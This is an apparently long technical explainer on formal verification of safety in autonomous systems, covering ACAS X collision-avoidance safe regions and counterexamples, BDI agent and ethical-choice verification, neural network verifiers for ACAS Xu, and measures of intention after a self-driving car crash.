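For example, two aircraft are flying level and head-on at the same height, closing at 800 ft/s. If the pilot reacts at once, the ownship takes 3.1 seconds to reach 25 ft/s and gains 39 feet in that time. The other 61 feet take 2.4 seconds. The advisory is therefore provably safe if the aircraft are more than about 5.6 seconds from coming within 500 feet of each other, so they must start more than about 4,900 feet apart.

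A pilot who responds slowly needs far more room. In the model, the pilot can accelerate up or down at up to g/3 during the delay, so after a three-second delay the ownship could be descending at 32 ft/s when the pilot begins to comply. It would then take 17.1 seconds to get 100 feet above the intruder, and the aircraft would have to start about 14,100 feet apart. The proof has to cover this case, even though few pilots would begin a descent during the delay.

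### Two formulas and a theorem

Jeannin and colleagues wrote each safe region in two ways. The implicit formula follows the lowest path directly. For a climb advisory, it requires that at every time t,

|r − r_v·t| > 500 or h < H(t) − 100.

Here r is the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed and h the intruder's height above the ownship at the start. H(t) is how far the ownship has risen relative to the intruder by time t on the lowest path.

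This form is convenient for a proof but slow to check billions of times, because it covers every t. The explicit formula describes the edge of the region and leaves time out. For the two level aircraft, the part of the edge that matters is

h < 25 × (r − 500)/r_v − 39 − 100.

Setting h to zero gives the 5.6 seconds again. The full formula has four such pieces for some advisories and two for others. Checking it takes only simple arithmetic.

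A program could in theory derive the explicit formula from the implicit one, but not in a reasonable time. The researchers worked it out by hand and then used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that the two are equivalent.

The safety theorem uses the notation of differential dynamic logic. Let C mean that the situation is in the safe region of the chosen advisory. Slightly simplified, the theorem is

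C → [((?true ∪ (choose an advisory; ?C)); choose an acceleration; move)*] (|r| > 500 ∨ |h| > 100).

Suppose the encounter starts in the safe region of the first advisory, and ACAS X switches only to advisories whose safe regions contain the situation at that moment. Then a near mid-air collision never occurs, however the pilot complies and however long the encounter lasts. The theorem doesn't depend on the table, so the same regions work for any version of ACAS X.

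"Clear of conflict" must be treated separately because the pilot may do anything under that advisory. Jeannin and colleagues count it as safe if ACAS X could still issue a provably safe advisory one second later.

### Comparing the table with the safe regions

The researchers checked run 13, the latest development version at the time. Its grid combines seven quantities:

| Quantity | Number of values |
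|---|---|
| Horizontal distance | 101 |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 |
| Direction of relative motion | 37 |
| Relative height | 45 |
| Ownship's vertical speed | 25 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | 25 |
| Current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 |

Multiplying these gives 648,591,384,375 grid points. At each point, a program tested whether the table's advisory was provably safe and, if it wasn't, whether any other advisory was. A point counts as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails this test and another advisory passes.

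| | Three-second delay | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Table's advisory is provably safe, or none is | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Only another advisory is provably safe | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% figure includes situations in which no advisory is provably safe, so calling ACAS X 97.7% safe on this evidence would be wrong.

The 2.3% is a share of grid points, so it doesn't mean that ACAS X gives poor advice in one encounter out of 43. Jeannin and colleagues counted every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft get into that situation. The designers also placed the points closer together where the danger is greater. Of the 45 relative heights, 17 lie within 400 feet of the ownship, a band that makes up only 5% of the grid's range.

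A counterexample also doesn't prove that the table's advisory is riskier than the alternative. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, a longer account of the project, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) note that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary. An advisory fails if any permitted pilot response, however unlikely, leads to a near mid-air collision. ACAS X uses probabilities instead. An aircraft in a steep climb may be more likely to level off than to keep climbing, so an advisory that fails in the straight-line model could still have the lower probability of a collision. The check uses the first of the four meanings of "safer" and the table mostly uses the second, so we should expect some disagreement.

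The check also leaves out everything between the grid points. Suppose the scores for climbing, levelling off and descending are 10, 8 and 0 at one point, and 0, 8 and 10 at the next. Halfway between, interpolation gives 5, 8 and 5. ACAS X would tell the pilot to level off there, even though levelling off is not the best choice at either point. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification of it.

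### Two counterexamples

In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 3,000 ft/min, and the two are closing horizontally at 180 ft/s. If neither pilot does anything, they are at the same height after 12 seconds, still 1,840 feet apart. By the time they come within 500 feet horizontally, the ownship is 744 feet above the intruder.

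The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once gains another 155 feet while levelling off, then flies level as the intruder descends. After 19.4 seconds the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and about 72 feet vertically, which is a near mid-air collision. Unless ACAS X changes the advisory in time, obeying it is worse than ignoring it. The advisory "maintain climb" would have been provably safe.

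Jeannin and colleagues traced this largely to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would be close horizontally, and the designers began improving the timing estimates as a result. But the proof may not have been needed to find the flaw. The 2016 paper gives a very similar example and says the ACAS X team had independently found the behaviour in simulations.

Another counterexample is less convincing. The ownship is flying level, and the intruder is 150 feet away horizontally and 1,000 feet higher, descending at 3,000 ft/min. Their relative horizontal speed is 20 ft/s, so they stay within 500 feet of each other horizontally for about 32 seconds. The table returns "clear of conflict". If the pilot happens to start climbing at g/3 in the next second, and ACAS X then orders a descent of 1,500 ft/min, the aircraft end up 99.84 feet apart vertically, just inside the limit. An immediate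 order to descend would have avoided this.

But this happens only if the pilot starts a sharp climb towards the intruder during that one second, and the aircraft fall short of the required separation by only 0.16 feet. ACAS X would also have about half a minute to order a faster descent, which this version of the model doesn't include.

### Allowing for later advisories

The designers of ACAS X told Jeannin and colleagues that the original safe regions were too restrictive. The system often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows, because pilots dislike unnecessary alerts. The researchers ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, which resolved many of them with later advisories.

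The 2016 paper therefore introduces safeable advisories, which are either already safe or can be made safe by a later advisory. To test a climb advisory, the researchers compute the lowest and highest paths the ownship could take before a second advisory takes effect. The first advisory is safeable if the strongest climb avoids the intruder even from the lowest path, or if the strongest descent avoids it even from the highest path. They proved this condition correct in KeYmaera X as well.

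A cluster of ten computers with 48 cores each took about eight days to run the comparison. The table gives the number of safeable counterexamples, in millions, for different assumptions about the pilot. The times in the table are the delays before the first and second advisories take effect.

| Pilot's acceleration before complying | 0 s, 1 s | 1 s, 2 s | 3 s, 5 s | 5 s, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
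| Almost none | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| Up to g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| Up to g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| Up to g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

Even the largest count is only 0.14% of the grid, so most of the original counterexamples were probably cases that ACAS X could still correct. The counts also depend heavily on the assumptions, with the largest about 28 times the smallest.

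In the first row, the count falls as the pilot gets slower, but this doesn't mean slower pilots are safer. Fewer advisories provably work when the pilot is slower, so a grid point can stop being a counterexample because it no longer has a safer alternative. The number of points with no safeable advisory rises along the same row, from 11.03 to 11.64 billion. Any count of missed safer actions has to be reported with this second number, or a system could appear to improve as its situation got worse.

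One of the safeable counterexamples shows how an early choice can rule out every good option later. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min. The intruder, 1,500 feet away and 300 feet higher, is descending at 3,000 ft/min. The two aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally from 12.6 to 19.6 seconds after the start. The pilot reacts to the first advisory after five seconds, and a second advisory takes effect after seven. The table's advisory is "maintain descent".

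The equations of motion give these positions for the ownship, to the nearest 5 feet, if the pilot follows any second advisory at g/3:

| First advisory | Second advisory | At 12.6 s | At 19.6 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain descent | None | 90 ft below intruder | 25 ft above |
| Maintain descent | Descend at 2,500 ft/min | 135 ft below | 75 ft below |
| Maintain descent | Climb at 2,500 ft/min | 80 ft above | 710 ft above |
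| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | None | 140 ft above | 665 ft above |

All three options that begin with "maintain descent" bring the aircraft within 100 feet vertically. The ownship can't descend fast enough to stay below the intruder, and after seven seconds it is too late to climb above it. An immediate order to climb would have worked without a second advisory. Jeannin and colleagues turned counterexamples like this into short test encounters for the designers.

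They also discussed ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could penalise unproved advisories when they optimise the table, adjust the scores in flight, or add a shield, which is a final check that replaces an unproved advisory with a proved one. Any of these would have to avoid alerting pilots too often. A shield based on the original safe regions would probably interrupt pilots in many encounters that ACAS X now resolves with a mild advisory, so the safeable regions look like the better basis.

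### Intruders that manoeuvre

All these results assume that the intruder flies in a straight line, but its pilot may well try to avoid a collision too, and may turn or climb the wrong way. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) treats the encounter as a game between the two aircraft. It proves that the ownship has a winning strategy, a way of flying that avoids a near mid-air collision whatever the intruder does within certain limits.

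In one of their models, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a maximum c. The ownship's pilot can't predict these changes, and compensates by accelerating at g/4 + c instead of g/4. If c is 2 ft/s², for example, the ownship accelerates at about 10 ft/s² instead of 8. Its acceleration relative to the intruder is then at least g/4 whatever the intruder does, so the original safe region still applies. This works only if the ownship can out-accelerate the intruder.

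Another model lets the intruder change the horizontal closing speed by turning or by speeding up. The safe region then has to work for every closing speed from zero to a fixed maximum. The intruder still can't turn round and chase the ownship.

The game's guarantee is weaker than the 2015 theorem's in one respect. The theorem guarantees that every response that complies with a safe advisory avoids a near mid-air collision, while the game guarantees only that at least one does, and the pilot has to choose it. A pilot who accelerates at the minimum rate of g/4 might not get clear of an intruder that is accelerating in the same direction.

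Cleaveland and colleagues also prove a safeable version for intruders that manoeuvre vertically, but not horizontally. The ownship never turns in any of the models. The extra realism makes the proofs much longer. The simplest of the seven models took 163 proof steps and 18 seconds to check, while the safeable model with a manoeuvring intruder took 2,782 steps and 23 minutes. The paper gives the new regions only in implicit form and doesn't repeat the comparison with the table, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 2015 counterexamples would remain.

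Simulation can compare whole systems under more realistic conditions. Cleaveland and colleagues cite a method by Lee and others that searches for encounters where TCAS avoids a near mid-air collision but ACAS X does not.

### ACAS X today

ACAS X is now a family of systems, including ACAS Xa for airliners. The FAA has had a technical standard for ACAS Xa since February 2020 and accepts the system as an alternative to TCAS II. But Maggard (2023), in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation, reported that nobody had yet applied for certification under that standard and that European rules did not yet allow ACAS Xa. In February 2026, the FAA (2026) signed a standard for detect-and-avoid systems that covers ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft.

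Interest in ACAS X grew after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. The airliner's TCAS gave no instruction to climb or descend because the aircraft was too low. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, US accident investigators concluded that ACAS Xa and the helicopter version, ACAS Xr, could have significantly reduced the risk. The comparison by Jeannin and colleagues isn't evidence for or against that conclusion because it left out the adjustments ACAS X makes near the ground.

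In December 2026, congressional leaders agreed on a bill that would require the FAA to plan how to advance ACAS X, as Walsh (2026) reports in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*. Both chambers still had to vote on it. Even if it passes, widespread use may be a long way off. The head of the FAA estimates that making ACAS X mandatory would take about a decade, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements*.

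The counts are for run 13, a version of ACAS Xa that predates the published standard, which the International Federation of Airworthiness dates to September 2018. The safe regions don't depend on the version, so anyone with a newer table could repeat the comparison. Checking a neural network trained to replace the table would require a different method, because the network has no list of grid points.

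## Can the decision-maker itself be proved to choose the safer option?

Jeannin and colleagues proved which advisories were safe and then compared the ACAS X table with the results. Other researchers start from the decision-making software and prove that it always picks the option it ranks as safer, which does not establish that the ranking is correct. For example, if a car's software ranks braking above swerving, a proof can show that it brakes whenever both are possible, but the proof would hold even if swerving were safer.

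The method of proof depends on how the software ranks its options. Some systems use explicit rules, and a model checker can explore everything the rules allow. Others use a neural network to score each action, and the proof has to cover every input the network might receive.

### Checking beliefs instead of the world

Many rule-based systems follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A BDI agent is a program that stores beliefs, which can be wrong, such as "the brakes have failed". It also stores its long-term goals (desires) and the goals it is currently pursuing (intentions). The programmer writes plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of steps.

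Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, propose verifying this program without modelling the world around it. The usual safety property is

□¬bad,

which means that at every future moment, nothing bad is the case. They replace it with

□B¬bad,

where B means "the agent believes". They read the new formula as saying that the agent never believes something bad is happening. Strictly, it requires a little more, because the agent must believe that nothing bad is happening, and an agent with no belief either way would fail.

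To check such a property, the engineer lists every kind of information that can reach the agent. The model checker then tries every combination of these each time the agent consults its sensors. Dennis and colleagues use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which runs the agent's actual code. This avoids the need for a separate model that might differ from the program, but the check is typically much slower than ordinary model checking.

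Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that searches a 3 × 3 grid for a person buried in rubble. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To prove with an automatic prover that the robot actually finds the person, they also had to assume that the sensors detect a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, that the robot is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. If the person can move, the proof fails, because the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

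This approach guarantees properties of the agent's decisions, not their outcomes. A robot with a broken sensor can drive past the person and still satisfy every property that AJPF proved. But the approach makes its assumptions about the world explicit, whereas in a detailed simulation they can be hidden in the code. It also suits software that replaces a pilot or driver, since it tests whether the software decides as a competent human would with the same information.

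Engineers still recommend this method. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives it as a reason to build robots around BDI agents, and notes that AJPF runs before the robot is deployed, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

### A robot that simulates its options

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a "consequence engine", a program that simulates each action available to a robot and removes all but the least harmful. The program compares actions with one another, which the search robot's properties don't do.

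An engineer first gives every outcome a severity, for example 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. The engine adds up the severities for humans and keeps the actions with the lowest total. If several remain, it does the same for the robot. The robot then takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. Suppose a person is walking towards a hole:

| Action | Severity for the person | Severity for the robot | Result |
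|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the goal | 10 (falls) | 0 | Removed in the first round |
| Block the person at the edge of the hole | 4 (collision) | 14 (collision and fall) | Removed in the second round |
| Block the person further away | 4 (collision) | 4 (collision) | Kept |

To verify the engine by itself, the researchers gave it four unnamed actions. Each could have any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. AJPF checked all 65,536 cases, with 16 combinations for each action. It proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put a human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action puts the robot or a human in the hole or involves a human in a collision.

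These are proofs about relative safety, since they hold even when every action is bad. But they take the engine's predictions as given.

The researchers also tested the engine in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. Two people each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at every step, and the robot could protect them by reaching them in time. AJPF exported the program to the probabilistic model checker PRISM, which calculated that the first person never fell into the hole and the second fell with probability 0.719.

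The engine had worked as designed. At the start, nobody was in immediate danger, so the robot went to the far corner, the safely reachable square closest to its goal. The hole then lay between it and the second person. The engine looks only one action ahead, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect when an action will leave the robot with only bad options. They could prove that a person never falls, provided the robot has a safe path to that person whenever it believes the person is in danger.

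The strict priority of humans over the robot is also a problem, because the engine would allow the robot to be destroyed to avoid even a minor harm to a human. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that saves itself by moving slightly too close to someone. This might be acceptable, but their language can't permit it.

### Ranking plans for an unmanned aircraft

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied the same idea to an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft normally follows the Rules of the Air. If it runs out of plans that obey them, it requests others from a separate planner and chooses the least bad one.

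The planner labels each plan with the concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people". Each concern has a rank, and a higher number means a more serious violation. Dennis gives a clear version of the rule for comparing plans in the slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. The planner first sets aside the concerns that both plans violate. The plan with the more serious remaining concern is worse. If their most serious remaining concerns have the same rank, the plan that violates more concerns is worse.

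The researchers tried three scenarios:

| Scenario | Plan | Concerns it might violate, with rank | Aircraft's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) | Chosen |
| | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), people (3) | |
| | Continue | Manned aircraft (4) | |
| Intruder keeps approaching | Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) | Tried first |
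| | Return to base | Collision with aircraft (4) | Tried second |
| | Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), collision with aircraft (4) | |
| Fuel runs low | Field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4) | |
| | Field with people | 500-foot rule (2), people (5) | |
| | Empty public road | 500-foot rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Chosen |

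Here, "safer" means breaking a less serious rule. The ranking does not depend on how likely a violation is or how bad it would be. A plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person therefore ranks below one that is certain to destroy the aircraft.

Dennis and colleagues verified the intruder scenario, letting the intruder appear or disappear at any time and each plan succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, they used AJPF to prove that if the current plan violates that concern, every plan the aircraft hasn't yet tried violates it or another at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states. The paper does not settle how well the method would scale.

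The four properties don't quite guarantee that the aircraft makes the best choice. Once turning left has failed, both remaining plans violate the most serious concern. The properties would therefore hold even if the aircraft tried an emergency landing before returning to base, although the landing violates two more concerns. Dennis and colleagues note that more properties of the same type can prove that the aircraft always makes the best choice.

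A fuller account followed in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016). The claim there is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". As *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) puts it, the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only if all the other options are worse. Dennis lists three ways in which the model checker varied the situation:

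- The plans had no names, and the checker tried every combination of violated concerns.
- The plans and their consequences were fixed, and the checker varied which plans were available.
- The plans and their consequences were fixed, and the checker varied which plans succeeded.

None of these checks can show that the planner labelled the plans correctly or that the ranking is right. For example, the first paper's printed program for the brake-failure scenario numbers the four concerns in the opposite order from the text. Under the paper's definition, that program would make the aircraft continue towards the manned aircraft. This is presumably a slip in the listing, but a proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either order.

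### Which properties can be specified?

Ideally, we would prove that a system always does the right thing, but that property is hard even to write down. People disagree about the right answer to many ethical dilemmas, so there may be no correct output to check against. In *Specifying Agent Ethics*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain this problem and identify two types of property that an engineer can specify.

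One property to prove is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always chooses the least bad option according to that theory. One example is a robot that follows Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which require it to avoid harming humans or letting them come to harm, obey orders, and protect itself, in that order of priority. The model checker gave the robot two or three possible tasks and tried every way the laws could rank each pair. It proved, for example, that if the robot chooses a task that violates the third law, every alternative violates the first or second.

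The other type of check is whether the program gives an agreed answer in a particular scenario. For the aircraft low on fuel, the researchers added an empty field to the list of landing sites and checked every combination of available sites. The aircraft landed on the public road only when the empty field was unavailable. A check like this can expose a bad ranking, but only in a scenario that someone thought to include.

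Dennis and Fisher argue that it wouldn't be enough for the people affected to read and approve the rules. They describe a smart home they had programmed themselves to follow the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. Getting people to safety had a value of 10, and having the lights on had a value of −1 because it uses electricity. When a fire broke out at night, people needed light to leave. Turning on the lights would have used a bad consequence as a means to a good one, so the rules prevented the home from evacuating people.

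The program had applied its theory correctly, and each rule looked sensible on its own. A scenario property, that the home should always evacuate if there is a fire, exposed the problem. The researchers who built the system couldn't at first agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means of escape.

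### Neural networks that score actions

A neural network takes in numbers, such as distances and speeds, and produces a score for each action. The system then takes the action with the best score. Because the network has no explicit beliefs or rules to inspect, verification means checking whether one action's score stays above another's for every input in a region.

*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2020) compares the ranges of scores that a network can give to two actions. If one action's whole range lies above the other's, this proves that it scores higher. Interval iteration applies the same test to risks. Bound propagation finds the score ranges by passing a range of inputs through the network one layer at a time.

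Take a network with one input, x, which is the distance to an obstacle in tens of metres. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 1),

and two outputs, where a higher score is better:

brake = 2h₁ − h₂ + 1.5 and swerve = h₁.

The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, is common in neural networks. We want to prove that braking scores higher at every distance from 0 to 20 metres, so x runs from 0 to 2.

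Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The score for braking is therefore between 2 × 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and 2 × 2 − 0 + 1.5 = 5.5. The score for swerving is between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't prove that either action always scores higher.

Part of the trouble is that the bounds are loose. Braking could score 0.5 only if h₁ were 0 while h₂ was 1, which no distance produces. Its true range is 1.5 to 4.5. But even the true ranges overlap, because braking gets its lowest score at one end of the region and swerving gets its highest at the other. Splitting the region in half solves both problems:

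| Range of x | Score for braking | Score for swerving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.5 to 5.5 | 0 to 2 | Undecided |
| 0 to 1 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 0 to 1 | Braking scores higher |
| 1 to 2 | 2.5 to 5.5 | 1 to 2 | Braking scores higher |

Both halves are proved, so the claim holds for the whole region. If a half were still undecided, the program would split it again.

Another option is to subtract the scores before calculating any bounds. The difference is h₁ − h₂ + 1.5, which lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so it is always positive and no split is needed. The best verifiers extend this idea by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input, which preserves some information about how the neurons vary together.

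Verifiers can also split on a neuron instead of the input. In the example, h₂ is zero when x is below 1 and rises with x above that. Each case contains only linear functions, which are easy to bound exactly. But every neuron that could be in either state may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. A verifier is practical only if its bounds settle most cases before it has to split them further.

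A verifier can disprove a claim by finding one counterexample. If the constant in the braking score were −0.5 instead of 1.5, swerving would score higher at every distance below 5 metres, and any of those distances would be a counterexample.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard test case is a set of 45 neural networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the encounter, and its five outputs are the scores for "clear of conflict" and four turns. The system chooses the action with the lowest score, so every comparison is reversed from the one in the example.

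Researchers usually check ten properties from a 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verifier. One requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. This means that at every point in that region, at least one turn must score better than doing nothing, though it can be a different turn at different points. A stricter property requires a strong right turn to have the best score when the intruder is close and approaching from the left, which takes four comparisons. Another property doesn't compare actions and only limits the score for "clear of conflict".

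The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2020, seeking a faster alternative, Corsi and colleagues estimated the range of each score from a sample of inputs and calculated a violation rate, the share of the input region where the property fails. In the altered braking example, the property fails for x below 0.5 in a region from 0 to 2, so the violation rate is 25%.

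On three ACAS properties, sampling estimated how often each property held to within 1% of the results from the formal verifier Neurify. Neurify took between four and six minutes per property, and sampling was more than five times as fast on average. But sampling can't prove that a property holds, because it can miss extreme values. In one test, the true range of an output was 0.0091 wide, and sampling underestimated it at 0.0063. Neurify's estimate before splitting the region was 11, which is far too wide but can't miss a violation.

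Corsi and colleagues point out that a violation rate is not the probability of a violation in use. Similarly, the share of ACAS X grid points with a missed safer advisory was not the probability of missing one in use. The violation rate was more useful for comparing networks that seemed equally good. When Corsi and colleagues trained a robot to navigate, the robot still reached its targets late in training, but its violation rate rose because it had learned to take shortcuts close to obstacles.

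Formal verifiers have since become much faster, so there is less reason to settle for sampling on networks of this size. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the tools that solved one ACAS Xu problem took between 1.2 and 114 seconds to find a counterexample. For several other ACAS Xu problems, the fastest tool took less than 2 seconds to show that there was no counterexample.

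*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that included 186 ACAS Xu problems, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six checked on one network each. Each problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. The best tools ran on graphics processors and combined linear bounds with splitting. α,β-CROWN came first, closely followed by Vibecheck, whose developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of the code.

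The difficulty of a proof depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. One benchmark in the 2026 competition takes existing problems, including some from ACAS Xu, and rewrites each network so that more of its neurons can switch between zero and active. Each rewritten network gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but the order of its scores is harder to prove.

### Can the verifiers be trusted?

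Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955.

A false counterexample is easy to detect because anyone can test it by running the network on it. But if a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers usually find out only if another tool produces a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore contain hidden counterexamples or have answers that are known in advance. A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to require every tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

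Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while a computer running the network rounds at every step. If two scores are almost equal, their order may depend on the software and hardware. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the region, and they accept the counterexample as a definite refutation only if a fixed reference program reproduces the violation. A counterexample that fails by no more than 0.0001 still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. The simplest precaution for an engineer is to prove that the scores differ by more than any rounding error.

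The 2026 competition also introduced a new property format that can refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. This lets engineers state more of the relational properties that matter for safety. For example, an engineer could ask whether the score for braking ever falls when an obstacle moves closer, or whether a retrained network ever prefers an action that the old one ranked last.

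### When does a better score mean a lower risk?

The proof about braking and swerving used only the numbers in the network, and no information about the car's brakes, the road or the obstacle. If someone swapped the labels on the two outputs, the same calculation would prove that swerving always scores higher. A proof that one action scores higher than another shows that the action is safer only if higher scores correspond to lower risk.

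Suppose each score is meant to equal some measure of safety, such as the probability of avoiding a crash multiplied by ten, and is never wrong by more than ε. If one action's score is more than 2ε higher than another's, that action must be safer by that measure, because errors in the two scores can account for at most 2ε of the gap. The braking proof guarantees a gap of at least 0.5, so it would establish relative safety if every score were accurate to within less than 0.25. Proving that accuracy requires a separate model of the risks. The proof must also cover the whole region, because a score can have a low average error on test data and still be far off somewhere in the region.

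An ACAS Xu network that perfectly reproduced the table of scores it learns from might still not choose the safest advisory. If the scores penalise needless alerts, as in ACAS X, an advisory with a slightly higher risk of collision can score better than a safer one. Proving the benchmark properties also establishes little about what happens after the turn. The property for an intruder straight ahead rules out "clear of conflict", but a network could satisfy it by always recommending a turn in the wrong direction.

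To close this gap, the proof has to include the vehicle's motion. One benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues does this for nine control tasks with two to six state variables. It combines the controller, the equations of motion and a learned safety certificate (a function that marks which states are safe) into a single network. The verifier must then prove that the system never moves from a state marked safe to one that isn't. This is a claim of absolute safety under one controller. To compare two actions in the same way, an engineer would also have to choose a follow-up policy.

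## After an accident, can it be shown that a safer action was available?

After a crash, investigators can run the earlier calculations on a record of what the car did. For each recorded moment, a model checker computes the probability of a crash under the car's policy, and the lowest and highest probabilities under any policy the car could have followed from there. If the probability under the car's policy is above the lowest one, a safer policy was available at that moment, at least in the model.

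In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues use the same three numbers to assess whether a car behaved as if it meant to crash. They think manufacturers should face a higher standard when their systems harm people intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental. Cano Córdoba develops the method further in the 2025 thesis.

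### Agency and the intention quotient

The agency at a state is the highest crash probability minus the lowest. It measures how much the car's choices can still change the outcome. The intention quotient locates the car's own policy between the two:

intention quotient = (own risk − lowest risk) / (highest risk − lowest risk).

It is 0 for the safest policy and 1 for the most dangerous. Suppose the car in the brake-or-swerve example swerves, ends up on the shoulder, rejoins traffic and crashes, and that its software always rejoins:

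| Moment | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Own risk | Agency | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the obstacle | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 1 |
| On the shoulder | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Crash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undefined |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the agency over all the states in a run. They also average the intention quotients, weighting each state by its agency so that moments when the car could change little count less. This run has an average agency of 0.165 and an intention quotient of 1.

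The quotient at the obstacle is 1 even though the safest policy also begins with a swerve, because the quotient reflects everything the software would do from that state on, and here the danger comes from rejoining later. To find out which action was at fault, investigators have to compare the individual actions at each state.

Multiplying a run's two averages gives its average avoidable risk, which is the car's own risk minus the lowest possible risk. This product shows more directly than either average alone whether a safer policy was available.

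### A car hits a pedestrian

The case study by Cano Córdoba and colleagues models a 60-metre street with a crossing, a slippery stretch and a parked truck that hides the pedestrian from the car. The car travels at up to 5 m/s and can brake, accelerate or coast. Braking or accelerating changes its speed by 1 or 2 m/s at random, but may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian also moves at random, up to a metre at a time, but tends to use the crossing and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states, and each query generally takes less than a second.

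A car that never moves would be very safe, so comparing every car with it would be unfair. The researchers therefore excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. The choice of permitted policies affects the result. If the permitted policies have risks from 0.2 to 0.6 and the car's own risk is 0.5, the agency is 0.4 and the intention quotient is 0.75. If investigators also permit a policy with no risk, the agency rises to 0.6 and the quotient to 0.83, although the car's behaviour is the same. The case study's restriction still seems to permit driving at 1 m/s, which is slower than most people would expect of a driver.

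The researchers considered a run conclusive only if its agency was at least 0.5. They counted such a run as evidence of intention if its intention quotient was at least 0.75, and as evidence against intention if the quotient was at most 0.25. They treated all other runs as inconclusive.

The recorded run had an intention quotient of 0.73 and an agency of 0.18. The car's policy was close to the most dangerous one throughout, but the safest policy was not much better, so the result was inconclusive about intention. The average avoidable risk was 0.73 × 0.18 = 0.13, so the probability of a collision was on average 13 percentage points higher than it had to be. The run therefore already showed that a safer policy was available in the model.

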